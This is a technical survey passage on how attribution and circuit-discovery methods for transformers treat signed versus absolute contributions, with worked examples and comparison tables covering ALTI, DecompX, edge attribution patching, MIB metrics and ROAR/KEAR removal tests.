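Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, object that a norm ignores direction, which matters because the tokens' vectors point in widely different directions. Their method, ALTI, gives a token a high score if its vector lies close to the output $y$:

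$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_j\|_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_k\|_1)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. In the example, $\|y\|_1$ is 2 and the three distances from the output are 1, 5 and 0. Subtracting gives 1, −3 and 2, and rectification turns the −3 into 0. After normalisation, the scores are 1/3, 0 and 2/3.

ALTI therefore ranks (3, 0) below (2, 0), because the longer vector overshoots the output. Rectifying the projections would instead give 3, 0 and 2. In ALTI, a vector that points the same way as the output but is more than twice as long scores zero. If two tokens contribute (5, 0) and (−3, 0), the output is again (2, 0), but both distances exceed 2, so both scores are zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

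Projections keep the sign of each contribution and add up to the length of the output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) criticises distance scores for lacking such a meaningful total. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024), which studies translation by large language models, replaces the distance with the dot product of a token's vector and the layer's output, divided by the length of the token's incoming vector. The sign then shows whether a token pushed the vector towards the layer's output, but not whether it made a particular word or class more likely.

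### Projecting onto a logit

To get a sign that refers to a word, a method has to project onto that word's direction. A language model computes the logit of a word $w$ as the dot product of its final vector with a learned vector $U_w$. The final vector is the sum of everything the layers have added, so the logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use this to score each token's vector in each layer by $T_j \cdot U_w$. (The same projection can also score whole heads and layers.)

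If $U_w$ is (1, 0), the three tokens in the example contribute +3, −3 and +2 to the logit. If another word has the vector (−1, 0), they contribute −3, +3 and −2 to that word's logit. The norms and the ALTI scores are the same for both words.

These scores are for the vectors entering a layer, which are mixtures of several input tokens. The full method, ALTI-Logit, divides each score among the input tokens using ALTI's shares from the earlier layers. For example, if one vector adds 10 to the logit and a token supplied half of that vector, the token gets 5. If the same token supplied a quarter of another vector that adds 4, it gets 1 more, for a total of 6.

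The shares are never negative, so ALTI-Logit keeps the sign only at the last step. Suppose the vector (2, 0) from the example adds 6 to a logit. ALTI-Logit assigns 2, 0 and 4 to the three tokens. Carrying the signed vectors forward would assign them 9, −9 and 6, which also add up to 6 but show that the second token lowered the logit.

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps one vector per input token through every layer and through the final classifier, where each vector becomes a signed score for each class. For each class, the tokens' scores add up to the logit.

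The nonlinear activation inside each layer is the hardest step to split into token contributions. DecompX multiplies each token's part of the activation's input by the same slope, which is the activation's output divided by its total input. This is DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a reference of zero. If opposing tokens keep a ReLU's total input below zero, the slope is zero, so even a token that raised the input gets no contribution through that ReLU.

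### Comparisons between the measures

In 2022, Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI with norms by deleting the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They used Euclidean distance in this test to isolate the effect of changing from length to distance. On BERT, the average fall was 0.134 with norms and 0.300 with ALTI for short film reviews, and 0.273 and 0.374 for a task about singular and plural verbs. They also measured how well the highest-scoring tokens alone preserved the prediction. ALTI did better on both measures for all three models and four datasets.

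The three-token example suggests one reason. If the first axis is the direction of the predicted class, deleting the two tokens with the largest norms removes +3 and −3, which leaves the logit unchanged. ALTI selects +2 and +3, the same tokens as the signed projection but in the opposite order. Rectification helps here by keeping opposing tokens out of the top ranks. But ALTI does not use the classifier, so it detects opposition to the layer's output rather than to a class. Ferrando and colleagues list the lack of separate explanations for each class as a limitation.

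Norms can be better at identifying where information came from. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) applied all three measures to Mamba, a family of language models that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. In one test, small models had to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so the correct source of each copied token was known. On Mamba-2, the average precision was 0.86 for norms, 0.71 for ALTI and 0.70 for ALTI-Logit. On Mamba-1, ALTI scored higher than norms, at 0.47 and 0.41 respectively. For matching words between a sentence and its translation, norms had a lower error than ALTI in 10 of 12 comparisons. A source word matters in these tasks even when its vector opposes the layer's output, so discarding opposing vectors can remove correct matches.

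*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared ALTI-Logit with AttnLRP and with the simpler form of relevance propagation that treats attention weights as constants. Each method was used to explain the difference between the logits of a verb's singular and plural forms, and a good explanation should rank the verb's subject near the top. The table gives the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank, so a perfect score is 1.

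| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.808 | 0.623 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.533 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.814 |
| Norm of the gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.366 |
| Gradient times input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.407 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.326 |

The best method differs between model families, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Signed methods don't always rank tokens well. Gradient times input is no better than random on GPT-2 small, and it does much worse than the unsigned gradient norm on BERT and GPT-2. The comparison also corrects an error in the 2023 evaluation of ALTI-Logit, which had treated the first subject in a sentence as the correct one even if it belonged to another verb. With the right subjects, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

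Arras and colleagues also scored the signs directly, counting a token as correct if it belongs to the subject and has a positive score, or lies outside the subject and has a score of zero or less. The three decomposition methods scored between 0.23 and 0.45, below the 0.50 for random signs. The gradient norm scored only 0.04 to 0.15, because a norm is positive for practically every token, so practically only the subject's tokens count as correct.

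This result may not count against signed scores, because the metric assumes that no other word can support the correct verb form. Arras and colleagues call that assumption inadequate. Another word in the sentence could legitimately help the model choose "are" over "is", and the metric would count that word's positive score as an error.

### Attention multiplied by its gradient

Another family of methods starts from the attention weights and uses the gradient to make them specific to a class. Let $A_h$ be the attention weights of head $h$ and $G_h$ the gradient of the target with respect to them. The method in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) multiplies the two, rectifies the products and averages over the $H$ heads:

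$$\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \max(0,\ G_h \odot A_h),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. *Token Transformation Matters* (2024) writes the formula with the gradient rectified instead of the product. The result is the same, because attention weights are never negative.

The order of rectifying and summing matters for attention heads, as it does for Grad-CAM's channels. The baseline version in *DEX-AR* rectifies after summing over heads, so its results may differ from the original method's.

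*Grad-SAM* (2022) gives a practical reason for rectifying early. It reports that many attention weights are close to zero but have negative gradients, and that the resulting negative products can together cancel the few large positive ones. For example, 50 weights of 0.01 with gradients of −1 add up to −0.5, which outweighs one weight of 0.4 with a gradient of +1. Rectifying before adding leaves 0.4. This is useful if the small terms are noise, but if the gradients are accurate, the small terms together have a larger effect than the one term the method keeps.

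Another reason not to carry negative values from layer to layer is that multiplying them can turn evidence against the class into evidence for it. The generic method multiplies the averaged matrices of successive layers, so a route with −0.5 in two layers would get +0.25. But each gradient already measures the effect on the final output, so both steps of this route lower the target score.

On the other hand, zero is a questionable cutoff for the gradient of an attention weight. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so the model can raise one only by lowering others. Suppose two tokens each receive a weight of 0.5 and have gradients of −3 and −1. Rectification sets both gradients to zero, but moving 0.1 of the attention from the first token to the second raises the target by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Such a shift raises the target if the token gaining attention has a gradient above the attention-weighted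 average, which is −2 here.

*Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) suggests that researchers settled on positive gradients partly because the alternatives gave poor results, and shows heat maps made with the complete gradient and with its absolute value. Some methods keep the sign. According to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), AttCAT combines features, gradients and attention weights into a token score whose sign shows whether the token helped or hurt the output.

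### What overlap with an object can show

DEX-AR uses the gradients of attention weights without multiplying them by the weights. The ablation on rectification had two settings, one using only the last layer and the other summing the maps of all layers. Each cell gives the overlap with the objects in the image (intersection over union, in per cent), first with signed and then with rectified gradients.

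| Model | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 24.54 → 33.05 | 31.56 → 36.34 |
| BakLLaVA | 27.80 → 32.87 | 35.09 → 35.85 |
| PaliGemma | 22.83 → 22.85 | 22.90 → 23.55 |
| Florence-2 | 27.01 → 26.91 | 30.44 → 32.48 |

The text of DEX-AR mixes results from two settings when reporting the gains from rectification. LLaVA's gain of 8.5 points comes from using only the last layer, but the gains for PaliGemma and Florence-2 come from using all layers, where LLaVA gains 4.8 points. With only the last layer, rectification made almost no difference for PaliGemma and Florence-2. DEX-AR calls the improvement consistent, but its size clearly depends on the model and the setting.

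Overlap can't show whether the discarded negative values were correct. For each image, the test applies 20 cut-offs, marks everything above each one and keeps the best result. Suppose two maps highlight a dog identically, but one also correctly shows that a sofa lowers the score for "dog", while the other gives the sofa a value of zero. At any cut-off above zero, both maps mark the same pixels, so the correct negative value doesn't improve the result.

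For the same reason, rectifying a single finished map would hardly change its score, so most of the improvement must come from rectifying before the method adds up heads, layers and generated words.

Even the signed version of DEX-AR discards some negative evidence. It weights each head by its largest gradient on an image token minus its largest gradient on a text token, and sets negative weights to zero. A head with image gradients of −5 and −1 and a largest text gradient of +1 gets a weight of max(0, −1 − 1) = 0. A head that responds to the image mainly by lowering the target may therefore get zero weight, whether or not the gradients are later rectified.

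The paper has a more suitable test, which measures how well the model still predicts the correct answer when parts of the image are covered, but it reports only overlap for the ablation on rectification.

### Looking for a test that favours signed scores

The best evidence for signed token scores comes from masking tokens. Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens in four text classification tasks and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. The table gives their results for BERT. GlobEnc is an earlier norm-based method.

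| Task | GlobEnc | ALTI | Integrated gradients | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.307 | 0.416 | 0.340 | 0.627 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.498 | 0.515 | 0.579 | 0.703 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 0.342 | 0.355 | 0.381 | 0.453 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 0.401 | 0.469 | 0.445 | 0.612 |

DecompX outperforms the other methods in the table by a wide margin, and it is the only one with signed scores. Integrated gradients normally produces signed scores, but Modarressi and colleagues reduced each token's vector to its norm, which removes the sign. Some of the gap may therefore come from that choice rather than a weakness of integrated gradients.

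DecompX was also better at identifying tokens the model did not need. When Modarressi and colleagues kept only the top 10 per cent of tokens on the sentiment task, accuracy fell by 2.64 points from 92.89 per cent. It fell by 7.34 points with the best competing vector method and by 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

One DecompX ablation comes close to testing the effect of the sign directly. It removes the classifier and scores each token by the norm of its final vector. This sharply lowered the result in the masking test, by more than leaving out the feed-forward layers or the biases did. Both versions start from the same vectors, so the drop comes from how they turn a vector into a number. But it can't be attributed to the sign alone, because the norm also discards the information about which directions matter to the class. For example, a vector with a large norm can have a class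 score of zero.

A cleaner test would rank the tokens by their class scores and again by the absolute values of those scores, so that the two rankings differ only in whether they use the sign. It should also mask the tokens with the most negative scores and check whether the class becomes more likely, as Ancona and colleagues did with pixels. Norms and rectified scores cannot predict this increase.

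This second check would also test a weakness in DecompX's signs. The model's biases belong to no token, so DecompX divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute value of the dot product between the bias and each token's vector. Suppose a classifier has a single output, two tokens contribute +2 and −1 to it, and the bias is +6. The tokens get 4 and 2 of the bias, so their scores become +6 and +1, and the second token now supports the class instead of opposing it. The tokens' order stays the same, which fits the finding that biases hardly affect the masking results. Masking the second token on its own would show which sign is right.

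## Ranking the parts of a circuit by signed or absolute effect

Token scores show which words affected an output, but not which parts of the model produced it. To find those parts, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can do a task much as the whole model does. They usually score every connection and keep the highest-ranked ones, so whether they rank by signed or absolute score determines which parts of the model appear in the explanation.

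### Patching and its approximation

A circuit's nodes are usually attention heads and feed-forward layers, and its edges connect the output of one node to the input of another. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

Activation patching measures the effect of a single edge by using two prompts. In the indirect-object task, the clean prompt might be "After Mary and John arrived, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The metric $M$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Researchers run the model on the clean prompt, give one edge the activation it had on the corrupted prompt, and record the change in $M$, which falls if the edge was helping the model favor "Mary" over "John".

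This takes a separate run for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If an edge has activation $e$ on the clean prompt and $e'$ on the corrupted one, its contribution is approximately

$$c_e = (e - e')^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial e},$$

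with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. This is gradient times input with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. A positive value means that the edge raises $M$. (Syed and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign.)

The estimate is rough. In a small model that completes Python documentation, it explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the effects measured by activation patching. For one outlying edge, corruption raised the metric, but by much less than estimated. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, as integrated gradients do.

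### Averaging over prompts

An edge can help on one prompt and do harm on another. The table compares three edges on two prompts.

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Signed mean | Magnitude of the mean | Mean magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | +2 | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always harms | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

As with SHAP values averaged over a dataset, the mixed edge scores 0 if we average its signed effects and 2 if we average their magnitudes. Here a score of 0 removes the edge from the circuit. Syed and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair of prompts, then average and rank, so all three edges tie. Hanna and colleagues keep the sign in the score and use the magnitude only to select edges. If the effects are averaged before the magnitude is taken, the mixed edge is removed and the other two still tie.

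A test that checks only the average of $M$ can fail to detect that the mixed edge was dropped. For example, if $M$ is 3 on both prompts with the edge and becomes 1 and 5 without it, the average is still 3.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, measured how often an edge's score changes sign across ten samples of the data. In GPT-2 small, 9.1 per cent of edges had both positive and negative scores on the indirect-object task. In Qwen-2.5, the share was 6.5 per cent on multiple-choice questions. They treat a change of sign as possible evidence of noise, but an edge that helps on some prompts and harms on others could produce the same pattern.

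*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring a whole head by adding up the absolute scores of all the edges attached to it, so edges with opposite effects both raise the head's score.

### Adding up token positions

Most automatic methods also combine an edge's effects at different token positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how much cancellation between positions changes the ranking of edges in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They ranked the edges once by taking the absolute value of the effect at each position before adding, and once by adding the signed effects across positions and then taking the absolute value for each prompt. As a control, they compared rankings made by the same rule on different subsets of the data.

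| Edges kept | Share that differs | Share in the control | Rank correlation | Correlation in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 0.760 | 0.985 |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 0.831 | 0.991 |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 0.877 | 0.992 |

For about one in six of the top edges, a place in the ranking therefore depends on when the method discards the sign. The signed sum is the right estimate if a circuit must include an edge at every position or at none, because it then approximates the effect of removing the whole edge. But it can't show that an edge has important but opposite effects at different positions.

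Summing absolute values avoids the cancellation but can overrate edges with many small effects. For example, an edge with an effect of +1 at eight positions scores 8 and outranks an edge with an effect of +6 at only one. When Haklay and colleagues compared ranking by the sum of the magnitudes with ranking by the largest magnitude, 17.5 per cent of the top 1 per cent of edges differed, against 3.6 per cent in the control.

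They solve this by scoring each edge separately at each position. On a task where the model must give a war an end year later than its start year, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and matched the model about as well. To handle prompts of different lengths, the method groups tokens by role, such as the subject of the sentence. It adds the signed scores within each group and averages the sums over prompts, so opposite effects can still cancel in both steps.

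### Heads that push against the right answer

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Its name mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two negative heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, also attend to names but lower those names' logits. Patching either of them increases the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

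A circuit without negative heads can perform the task better than the model it is meant to explain. Suppose the name movers contribute +5 to the logit difference and the negative heads contribute −2, so the model's logit difference is 3. A circuit that contains only the name movers has a logit difference of 5. It gives the right answer but omits the heads that make the model less confident.

The evidence from the full circuit is less clear. Its average logit difference was 0.46 away from the model's 3.56. A simpler circuit was only 0.1 away, even though it left out both the negative heads and the backup heads, which take over when name movers are missing. The errors from leaving out these two groups may have offset each other, so a close match in the average doesn't prove that a circuit contains the right parts.

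Wang and colleagues also test completeness, which here means that the circuit and the model should stay alike when both lose the same heads. (This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions.) If $F$ is the average logit difference, then

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit $C$, where $M$ now stands for the whole model. The simpler circuit failed this test more easily. After the removal of random heads or of a whole class of heads, the model did much better than the circuit.

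This is probably stronger evidence about the backup heads than about the negative ones, since the backup heads keep the model working. Removing all the name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent. Removing only the negative heads from the circuit would better test whether they are needed. Even the full circuit was incomplete. A search for the most damaging sets of heads found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

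### Highest score or same behaviour

A signed ranking is right when the aim is to find the parts that make a model good at a task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study the inside of language models, separate this aim from reproducing the model's behaviour. They start from a ratio called faithfulness,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

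where $m(C)$ is the metric when everything outside the circuit is corrupted, $m(N)$ is the metric for the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric when everything is corrupted. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. The benchmark then summarises circuits $C_k$ of different sizes, where $k$ is the share of edges they contain:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

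The circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases with the circuit's score, even when that score exceeds the model's. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit departs from the model in either direction, so its best value is 0. Mueller and colleagues rank edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

The choice of ranking makes a large difference. With EAP-IG on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2, the signed ranking gave a CPR of 3.20, so the circuits' logit difference was on average more than three times the model's. Ranking by magnitude gave a CMD of 0.04, so the circuits' logit difference was on average within 4 per cent of the model's. Both areas mostly reflect large circuits, because circuits with fewer than 5 per cent of the edges make up only a twentieth of the range of sizes.

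*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding negative components. Suppose a model has four components with effects of +5, −4, +3 and −1, which add up to 3. Adding them from largest to smallest magnitude gives totals of 5, 1, 4 and 3. The circuit with the two strongest components has only a third of the model's score, while a circuit with only the +3 component matches the score exactly but leaves out both of them.

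The objection is fair, but it isn't a reason to prefer a signed ranking. Adding the components in signed order gives 5, 8, 7 and 3, which is further from the model at the middle sizes. A low CMD shows that the circuit behaves like the model, but doesn't show that it contains the most important parts.

Nikankin and colleagues tried a compromise that reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the highest positive scores and fills the rest by magnitude. On its own, this improved CMD in three of six combinations of model and task, and the best share varied between combinations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports private test results for Nikankin and colleagues' combined method. Its CMD was within 0.01 of ordinary EAP-IG's in eight of nine comparisons and much worse in the ninth, at 0.45 against 0.14.

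Nikankin and colleagues also tried removing edges with unstable signs. This improved CPR in all six combinations but worsened CMD in four, in one case from 0.025 to 0.285. CMD may have worsened because some of the unstable edges are needed to reproduce the model's behaviour, or because the filter leaves too few edges to fill the larger circuits. The filter is also easier to pass than it seems, because it divides the spread between resampled averages by the square root of the number of resamples, even though that spread already measures the uncertainty of the average.

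### A target that removes the sign

A signed ranking is useful only if the metric distinguishes help from harm. Some researchers replace the logit difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It suits tasks with several acceptable answers because it doesn't require choosing one right and one wrong token. But the divergence from the clean output is zero on the clean run, so any change to that output raises it, whether the change helps or harms.

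Suppose a model gives two names a probability of 0.5 each. Patching one edge lowers the correct name's probability to 0.3, and patching another raises it to 0.7. The logit difference changes by −0.85 and +0.85, but the KL divergence from the original output is 0.087 both times. If edges are scored by this divergence, ranking by signed effect and ranking by magnitude give the same order, and neither shows which edge had been raising the correct name's probability.

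Zhang and colleagues warn that this loss of direction can lead EAP-IG to omit important negative components when KL divergence is the target. The warning applies fully to activation patching but only partly to EAP-IG. On a blended input, the correct name is often less likely than on the clean prompt. An edge that raises its probability then reduces the divergence, and an edge that lowers it increases the divergence, so their scores have opposite signs. However, these signs are relative to the model's clean output, not the correct answer. If the model gives the wrong name a higher probability on the clean prompt, an edge that raises that probability can look helpful.

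Plain edge attribution patching can't use this divergence as its target. Syed and colleagues point out that the divergence is at its minimum on the clean run, so every gradient there is zero.

### Pruning attribution graphs

The attribution graphs in Anthropic's circuit-tracing work (2025) are made of features, which are smaller parts than whole heads and layers. A transcoder, a trained substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, divides their activity into many features, and the graph shows how these features affect one another on a single prompt. The graph has to be pruned to be readable.

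*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) describes ranking nodes by influence, the share of the output's attribution that flows through each node. The calculation normalises the weights of the edges into each node, multiplies the weights along every path to the output, and adds the products. The standard version starts from the most likely next tokens, weighted by probability, so a feature can rank highly for supporting "Rome" even if the user wants to know why the model said "Paris". Friedman and Song start from a single token instead.

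The choice between signed and absolute values affects the normalisation, as it does in relevance propagation. Signed shares can cancel between paths and can exceed 1. Shares computed from absolute values avoid both problems, but the reader then needs the signs of the original edges to tell supporting inputs from opposing ones.

Friedman and Song track direction differently. They edit a fact in Gemma-2, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compare the graphs before and after. They separate features whose activation rose from those whose activation fell, then rank each group by magnitude. Activating the top 5 per cent of the rising features in the unedited model raised the new answer's logit by 9.98 relative to the average logit. Activating the same number chosen by influence alone raised it by 5.90. The two rankings were about equally effective at suppressing the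 old answer (−42.4 and −41.3). However, a rise in activation isn't necessarily a positive contribution, since a feature that appears after the edit could work against the new answer.

### When the sign is the finding

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studies why language models use a word after being told not to. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. The model still used the word in 5 per cent of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44 per cent when it was at least 0.8.

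Rana used direct logit attribution, which projects the output of each attention or feed-forward layer onto the logit of the forbidden word, much as ALTI-Logit does with token vectors. If the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed, the contributions of all layers and the input embedding add up to the logit. The table shows the last layer's average contributions for words that had a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction.

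| Outcome | Feed-forward | Attention | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model avoided the word (465 prompts) | +9.66 | −1.18 | +8.48 |
| Model used the word (438 prompts) | +12.43 | −0.78 | +11.65 |

Attention lowers the forbidden word's logit, while the feed-forward layer raises it. When the model fails, the feed-forward layer raises the logit by 2.77 more and attention lowers it by 0.40 less. Without the instruction, the contributions are almost the same for both groups of prompts. The difference between the groups is more informative than the +12.43 itself, because a contribution to a single logit can include an amount added to every word's logit.

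Rectifying these numbers would remove attention from the explanation. Taking their absolute values would show that attention had a smaller effect in failures, but not that it suppressed the word. Attention weights didn't distinguish failures from successes either. The forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes.

Rana also patched 250 prompts, half of them failures, by replacing the model's internal vector at the point of answering with the one from a run without the instruction. In layers 24 and 25, this raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.02 to 0.07 in successes and lowered it by 0.14 to 0.15 in failures. Part of this contrast results from defining the groups by whether the model used the word. But an average over all 250 prompts would be only about −0.05 and would hide that the instruction's effect in these layers has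 opposite signs in the two groups.

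## How the treatment of sign changes the grade an explanation receives

Researchers often grade an attribution method by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how much the model's output changes. The treatment of sign determines which features rank highest, so the same contributions can score well in one test and badly in another.

### Three removal orders

The table uses the four-feature model with score $3x_A - 3x_B + x_C$, whose features contribute +3, −3, +1 and 0. The score is 1 with all four features present.

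| Order | Sequence | Score after each removal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest signed value first | A, C, D, B | −2, −3, −3, 0 |
| Largest magnitude first | A, B, C, D | −2, 1, 0, 0 |
| Lowest signed value first | B, D, C, A | 4, 4, 3, 0 |

Removing the features with the highest signed values first tests whether a method finds the evidence for the target. If it does, the score should fall quickly. Removing those with the lowest values first keeps that evidence until the end, so the score should stay high. Removing those with the largest magnitudes first tests whether a method finds everything that matters, in either direction. A fall in the score is a poor measure of success here, since removing A and B, the two strongest features, returns the score to 1.

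A rectified map can't specify the first or third order completely, because B and D tie at zero.

### Removing features and retraining

These tests have a weakness unrelated to sign. A photograph with most of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall for that reason alone. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) therefore introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-ranked share of features from every image and trains new models on what is left, five for each method and share. If the new models are much less accurate, the removed features were important.

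The test worked as intended on artificial data. When a ranking wrongly put uninformative features first, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the features had been removed and only informative ones were left to remove. But on real images, many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation ranked the pixels, accuracy didn't fall until 70 per cent of them had been removed.

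### How negative features leak the class

Cai and colleagues blame much of this on the removal order. Features with negative contributions remain until the end, and many of them are highly informative about the class, so a retrained model can learn to use them.

Their Theorem 1 concerns "secondary evidence", which consists of features that the class being explained, $y$, shares with another class, $y^*$, but that are more informative about $y^*$. Such features can contribute negatively to $y$. In one MNIST example, the negative pixels of a 7 form a 1. Weak positive contributors, which raise a class's logit but lower its probability, are another source of negative scores on the object itself.

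The theorem states that the mutual information between the shared features $S_2$ and the class rises after the removal:

$$\tilde I(S_2; y) > I(S_2; y).$$

ROAR removes the shared features from images of $y^*$, where they have high positive scores, but leaves them in images of $y$, where their scores are negative. Any image that still contains them must then belong to $y$, so knowing that they are present reduces uncertainty about the class. Mutual information measures this reduction.

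Suppose there are ten classes with ten images each, and a feature appears in five images of $y$ and all ten of $y^*$. Before the feature is removed from the images of $y^*$, a third of the images with the feature belong to $y$. Afterwards all of them do, and the mutual information between the feature and membership in $y$ rises from 0.06 to 0.19 bits. The feature itself hasn't changed, but the removal depended on each image's class and so added information about the class to the data.

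The theorem does not always hold, because its proof relies on a first-order approximation. Suppose there are three equally common classes, and the feature appears in a tenth of the images of $y$, all of those of $y^*$ and none of the third class. Before the removal, the feature is good evidence against $y$, worth 0.13 bits. Afterwards it identifies $y$ with certainty, but it is worth only 0.05 bits because it is so rare. The leak therefore occurs only with features that are reasonably common in $y$, as shared shapes and textures often are.

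### Keeping the top features instead

The simplest remedy, |ROAR|, removes features by magnitude, so it also removes strongly negative ones. Cai and colleagues report only one result for it, in which accuracy ended 6 per cent below that of random removal. This is the expected direction for a good explanation, since removing the features it ranks highest should reduce accuracy more than removing features at random.

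Redundant features can still distort |ROAR|. Suppose a fifth feature, E, is always equal to A, but the model doesn't use it. E's contribution is zero, so |ROAR| removes it among the last. After A is removed, a retrained model can use E instead, and its accuracy barely falls even though the explanation was right.

Cai and colleagues prefer KEAR ("keep and retrain"), which removes the features with the lowest signed values first and retrains on the top-ranked ones, so high accuracy is a good result. They compared it with ROAR on MNIST with a small convolutional network, on CIFAR10 with a WideResNet, and on STL10, which has larger photographs, with an EfficientNet-B0. The table gives the accuracy in per cent with 90 per cent of the features removed, averaged over five runs.

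| Dataset and test | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, KEAR (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR10, ROAR | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR10, KEAR | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| STL10, ROAR | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL10, KEAR | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

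Under ROAR, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all do worse than random on every dataset, and integrated gradients do worst on MNIST. Under KEAR, all three beat random, and integrated gradients always come first, followed by SmoothGrad and the plain gradient.

Cai and colleagues expected that order on theoretical grounds and treat the agreement as support for their test. This is somewhat circular, since the test is meant to show which method is best. Integrated gradients also has an advantage, because the test replaces removed features with the same baseline the method uses.

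KEAR probably leaks the class as well. In the ten-class example, it would keep the shared feature in images of $y^*$ and remove it from images of $y$, so the feature would identify $y^*$ with certainty. The leak makes explanations look worse under ROAR and better under KEAR.

The two tests are more informative together. If the signs are right, the features with the highest scores should be more useful than those with the lowest, so accuracy should be higher under KEAR than under ROAR. Integrated gradients pass this check on all three datasets, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad pass on MNIST but fail on CIFAR10 and STL10. This makes sense because a gradient's sign has a more consistent meaning on MNIST than in photographs, where important pixels can be at either end of the ranking.

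The ROAR paper had also tried keeping the top features but concluded that this test distinguished poorly between methods. Cai and colleagues reply that its comparison mixed signed maps with unsigned versions of integrated gradients. Removing the highest values first from an unsigned map means removing the largest magnitudes first, so ROAR in effect ranked features by value in signed maps and by magnitude in unsigned ones.

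### Fine-tuning and the two orders on ImageNet

Retraining a large network for every method takes a lot of computation, and the new network can learn to use features that the original did not use. KAFT ("keep and fine-tune") therefore continues training the original network on part of the data. KAFT-C adjusts only the final classification layer, which makes it about 100 times faster than KEAR. |RAFT-C| removes the largest magnitudes first and also adjusts only that layer. Because the earlier layers stay fixed, redundant features distort |RAFT-C| less than they distort |ROAR|.

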